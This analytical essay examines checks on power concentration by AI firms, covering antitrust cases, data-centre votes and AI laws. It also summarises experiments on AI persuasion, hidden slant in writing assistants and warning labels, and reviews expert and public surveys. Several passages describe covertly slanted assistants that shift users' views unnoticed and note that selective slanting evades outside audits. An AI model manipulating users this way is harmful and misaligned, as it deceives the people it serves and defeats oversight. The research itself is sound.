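Courts have reached different conclusions about whether large technology firms hold illegal monopolies. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology. But Judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta that November, finding that Meta did not have a monopoly because it faced competition from TikTok and others.

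Antitrust cases are slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and obtained remedies almost five years later, whereas since 2024 the leading AI model has typically held first place for about seven weeks. Courts are better suited to the parts of the industry where dominance lasts, such as chips and cloud computing.

In its newest inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil demands for information about security incidents and privacy, Infobae reports. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The companies have to answer, but the demands don't require them to change anything and don't seem to concern market power.

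### Data centres and local voters

Local governments can refuse the land, water and building permits that data centres need. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Candidates who campaigned on the subject won the governorship of Texas and a Senate seat in Ohio, two of the states with the most construction.

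When a town refuses a data centre, the developer may simply build it elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously declined to annex land for a large data centre known as Project Blue, and the developer went on with plans to build it outside the city. Refusals by dozens of towns at once would be harder to avoid. Towns don't need expertise or campaign money to oppose data centres, and AI firms can't do without the land and power lines.

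| Measure | What it compels | Status | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publishing safety plans, reporting incidents | In force | Safety |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports | From January 2027 | Safety |
| EU AI Act | Testing and documents; changes or withdrawal if ordered | Enforceable since August 2026 | Safety |
| Google search judgment | Sharing data, ending exclusive contracts | Ordered in 2025; Google appealed | Dispersing power |
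| FTC inquiry | Answers to questions | Under way | Consumer protection |
| Local votes on data centres | Limits on building | Varies by city | Protecting residents |
| White House Accord | Nothing a court can enforce | Signed in September 2026 | Safety |

The progressive Democrat Greg Casar wants the new House majority to protect workers from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey has talked of subpoenas. Shortly before the election, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom ends in a crash. A House majority can summon executives and obtain documents, but it can't make law without the Senate and, usually, the president.

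### Do the rules protect the largest firms?

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence for the common objection that compliance costs favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more often, so concentration among suppliers rose 17 percent. Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, but it persisted in advertising, where Google was already strong.

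The American AI laws reduce this danger by exempting small companies. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. If complying cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in sales would pay nothing, a company just over the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, and one with $100 billion in sales would pay 0.005 percent. The burden would be heaviest for a mid-sized challenger, but 1 percent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it survives, because training a leading model costs far more than complying.

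The European threshold has no revenue test and is a tenth as high. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute put Mistral's larger models above it, so Europe's best-known challenger has the same basic duties as Google. The objection is stronger in Europe, though the Act excuses open-weight models below the threshold from some paperwork.

Some leading AI firms and their executives have opposed these laws, which suggests that the laws do not mainly protect the leaders. OpenAI's president has helped pay for the campaign to override state laws, and Meta refused to sign the European code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Anthropic supports stricter rules, and its critics suspect that it expects to profit from them. They may be right, since a careful company loses less when the law forces its rivals to be careful too, but the rules could still be worth having.

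A rule that limits supply, like the hypothetical licence for only two developers, would protect incumbents far more than a duty to publish safety plans would. Restrictions on data centres could also protect incumbents, though less, because the hyperscalers already own many data centres, and these become more valuable each time a town refuses a newcomer's site.

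## Experiments on AI persuasion, and surveys of experts and the public

Elections, lawsuits and local refusals restrain AI firms only while people form their own opinions. An owner who could change those opinions through a widely used AI system would weaken these checks without changing any law, which is why most arguments about entrenchment discuss control of information. Persuasion is the part of step four that researchers can test by experiment. They have measured how much a conversation with an AI model changes people's views, and tested whether a slant that users don't notice changes them too.

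### AI models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

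The human persuaders were experienced debaters and canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

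| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

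The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI model to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Its lead might be smaller in a televised debate, where nobody can say so much, but the experiments covered only text. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

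A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The result may not carry over to larger sums, because a pound received a few minutes earlier is easy to give away.

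Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

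### A slant that users do not notice

In those experiments, the AI argued for a position. The owner of a popular assistant could try to influence users less visibly, by slanting the help the assistant gives with other tasks.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

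Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant offered to complete their sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they didn't accept its suggestions. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice that their views had changed.

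Half a point on that scale is an eighth of its length, or 12.5 points out of 100. The AI models achieved about as much by arguing openly, though the issues and questions were too different for a close comparison.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had participants make a budget decision with a chatbot that had an undisclosed slant. Participants generally trusted it as a neutral helper. Moderates often considered both sides and sometimes changed their minds, but the study also reports a backlash among users whose values clashed with the chatbot's.

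The writing experiments come closest to what an AI firm could do, because people already use such firms' products to draft letters and reports. But the experiments measured opinions straight after one task. Over a year, slanted suggestions might change opinions a lot, or users might learn to ignore them.

### Do warnings help?

Warnings can make people much less swayed by an AI that is arguing for a position. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may give only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Telling participants which side the model would take made no clear difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

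A stronger remedy is an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who saw these disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

In the writing-assistant experiments, neither warning people about the bias nor telling them about it afterwards made a meaningful difference. This may be because people composing their own argument don't feel that anyone is trying to persuade them, so even when warned they see nothing to resist. If so, warnings protect people least where an AI firm could most easily slant its product.

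Warnings can also do harm. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) recruited people who believed common misconceptions and told some of them that the AI favoured the opposing party. This made the AI less persuasive. A politician could use the same method to discredit an accurate assistant.

An owner who slants an assistant is unlikely to attach a warning to it, so someone else would have to require one. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. This may not be enough, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment, also tested a label disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade, and found that this reduced persuasion.

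Competing assistants might protect people better than any label. None of these experiments tested this, because each participant dealt with only one AI system and nobody argued the other side. An encouraging older study, *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, found that when people heard strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. Several developers also sell models that can make a political case. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argue about immigration and the minimum wage, so a campaign that one developer turned away could probably go to another, unless the leading developers all refused the same side.

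### What stands between a conversation and an election

A 13-point shift in opinion on a policy does not mean that 13 percent of voters change sides. People hold firmer views about famous candidates than about zoning or tuition fees. In tests by Hause Lin and colleagues before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points out of 100, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by less than 2.

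Getting voters' attention is a further obstacle. Participants in the British experiments were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters give a campaign that much time. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. An assistant that people already use every day has their attention, though most of what they ask it has nothing to do with politics.

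A slanted assistant's effect on an election depends on how many voters use it and how soon afterward they vote. As an invented example, suppose 30 of every 100 voters discuss the election with the same assistant, and 5 percent of them would switch to its favored candidate if they voted the next day. That is 1.5 voters in 100, which changes the margin between two candidates by 3 points. If they vote many months later and only 15 percent of the effect has lasted, the margin changes by about 0.45 points, still more than the roughly quarter-point margin by which Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020. But an owner who wanted lasting control would have to win many elections, including those that were not close, while opponents campaigned against it.

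The owner would also have to avoid detection. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The episode shows that someone inside a company can easily change what a chatbot tells people, but that a clumsy attempt fails quickly. A subtle slant would be harder to spot. Researchers can look for one by asking several models the same question thousands of times and comparing the answers, but this works poorly if a model slants its answers only for certain users or if outsiders can't access it.

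Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns and governments might get better systems than their opponents. Or both sides might have equally good systems, and the developers would gain power by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. The second possibility is more relevant to an alliance of AI firms and officials, since a government could press a developer to turn away the government's opponents. The researchers also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with larger organisations.

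### What 272 experts thought

Experiments cannot show how likely power is to concentrate over several years, so researchers have also surveyed experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

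The researchers invited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and let others volunteer. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a colleague's recommendation, 20 percent completed the survey. Nearly half of the experts who named their employer worked at universities, and nine worked for leading AI companies.

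One of the risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The survey defined it as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", especially those that own or can use powerful AI, leading to unfairly shared benefits and greater inequality. This definition covers concentrated wealth and concentrated power, two of the conditions that people often confuse, and doesn't require the power to be permanent.

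Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know well, and 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The main results for power centralization were:

- Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest of the 24 risks. The three above it all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little.
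- If governments and companies carried on as before, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 18 percent. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures it was 11 percent.
- When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, with 26.8 percent.

If the experts had picked their top three risks at random, 12.5 percent would have chosen each one. They chose power centralization about twice that often, but more than three-quarters left it out of their top three.

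The 18 percent covers many kinds of catastrophic harm, not just entrenched power. The survey counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion or led to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", among other possibilities. These outcomes differ greatly in scale. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost about $4 trillion in market value, 40 times the survey's threshold, and the economy didn't collapse. Some experts clearly had ordinary business losses in mind. One explained a rating of "severe", the level below catastrophic, with a scenario in which large firms squeeze out AI start-ups, whose investors lose up to $10 billion.

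The experts also disagreed widely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 18 percent figure runs from 12 to 25 percent, but this describes uncertainty about the average, and individual opinions varied more. Saeri and colleagues report especially strong disagreement about the chance of catastrophe from risks such as power centralization, which have no historical record to base an estimate on.

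The mix of respondents could have raised the survey's estimates. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and those who study a particular risk may be more worried still. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

The experts' judgements are not independent of one another either, since they read each other's reasons between rounds and probably knew much of the same literature. Saeri and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* to help explain why the risk persists even with countermeasures, and some of the experts may have had that paper in mind when they answered. The experts' ratings show that people who work on AI risk take the argument seriously, but they add little evidence that it is right.

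### What the public thinks

Most Americans had little or no confidence in AI companies even before the disputes of 2026. In an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-eight percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. The 1,013 AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately gave similar answers. Fifty-five percent had little or no confidence in the companies, and 56 percent worried more that regulation would not go far enough.

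Support for regulation can depend on whether a survey question includes its drawbacks. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or put fast development first even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. But slower development is an abstract drawback, and people might answer differently if the rules threatened their pension or a yearly dividend from a public AI fund.

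The closest large poll on AI companies' political influence asked about social media companies instead. In February 2024, Pew asked 10,133 adults whether social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, too little or about the right amount. Seventy-eight percent said too much, including large majorities of both parties. Meta and Google own social media platforms and also develop AI, but the poll doesn't show what people think of companies without such platforms, such as Anthropic and Nvidia.

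These polls measure what worries people, which is a poor guide to how dangerous something is, because people can fear a harmless technology or overlook a harmful one. The polls are better evidence about step four, because a government that wants to restrain AI firms needs public support. They suggest that the support exists, but not that people care enough about the subject to change their vote.

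None of these surveys asked about an alliance of AI firms, banks and governments. The Delphi study treated finance as one of the industries most vulnerable to AI, and governments as among those most responsible for preventing harm. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the results, according to Saeri and colleagues. One expert described part of such an alliance unprompted, imagining that the three largest AI companies sold personal data to a government that used it for surveillance. Pew asked about companies and government in separate questions, and 62 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Many people evidently distrust both, but the answers don't show whether they expect companies and government to restrain each other or to work together.
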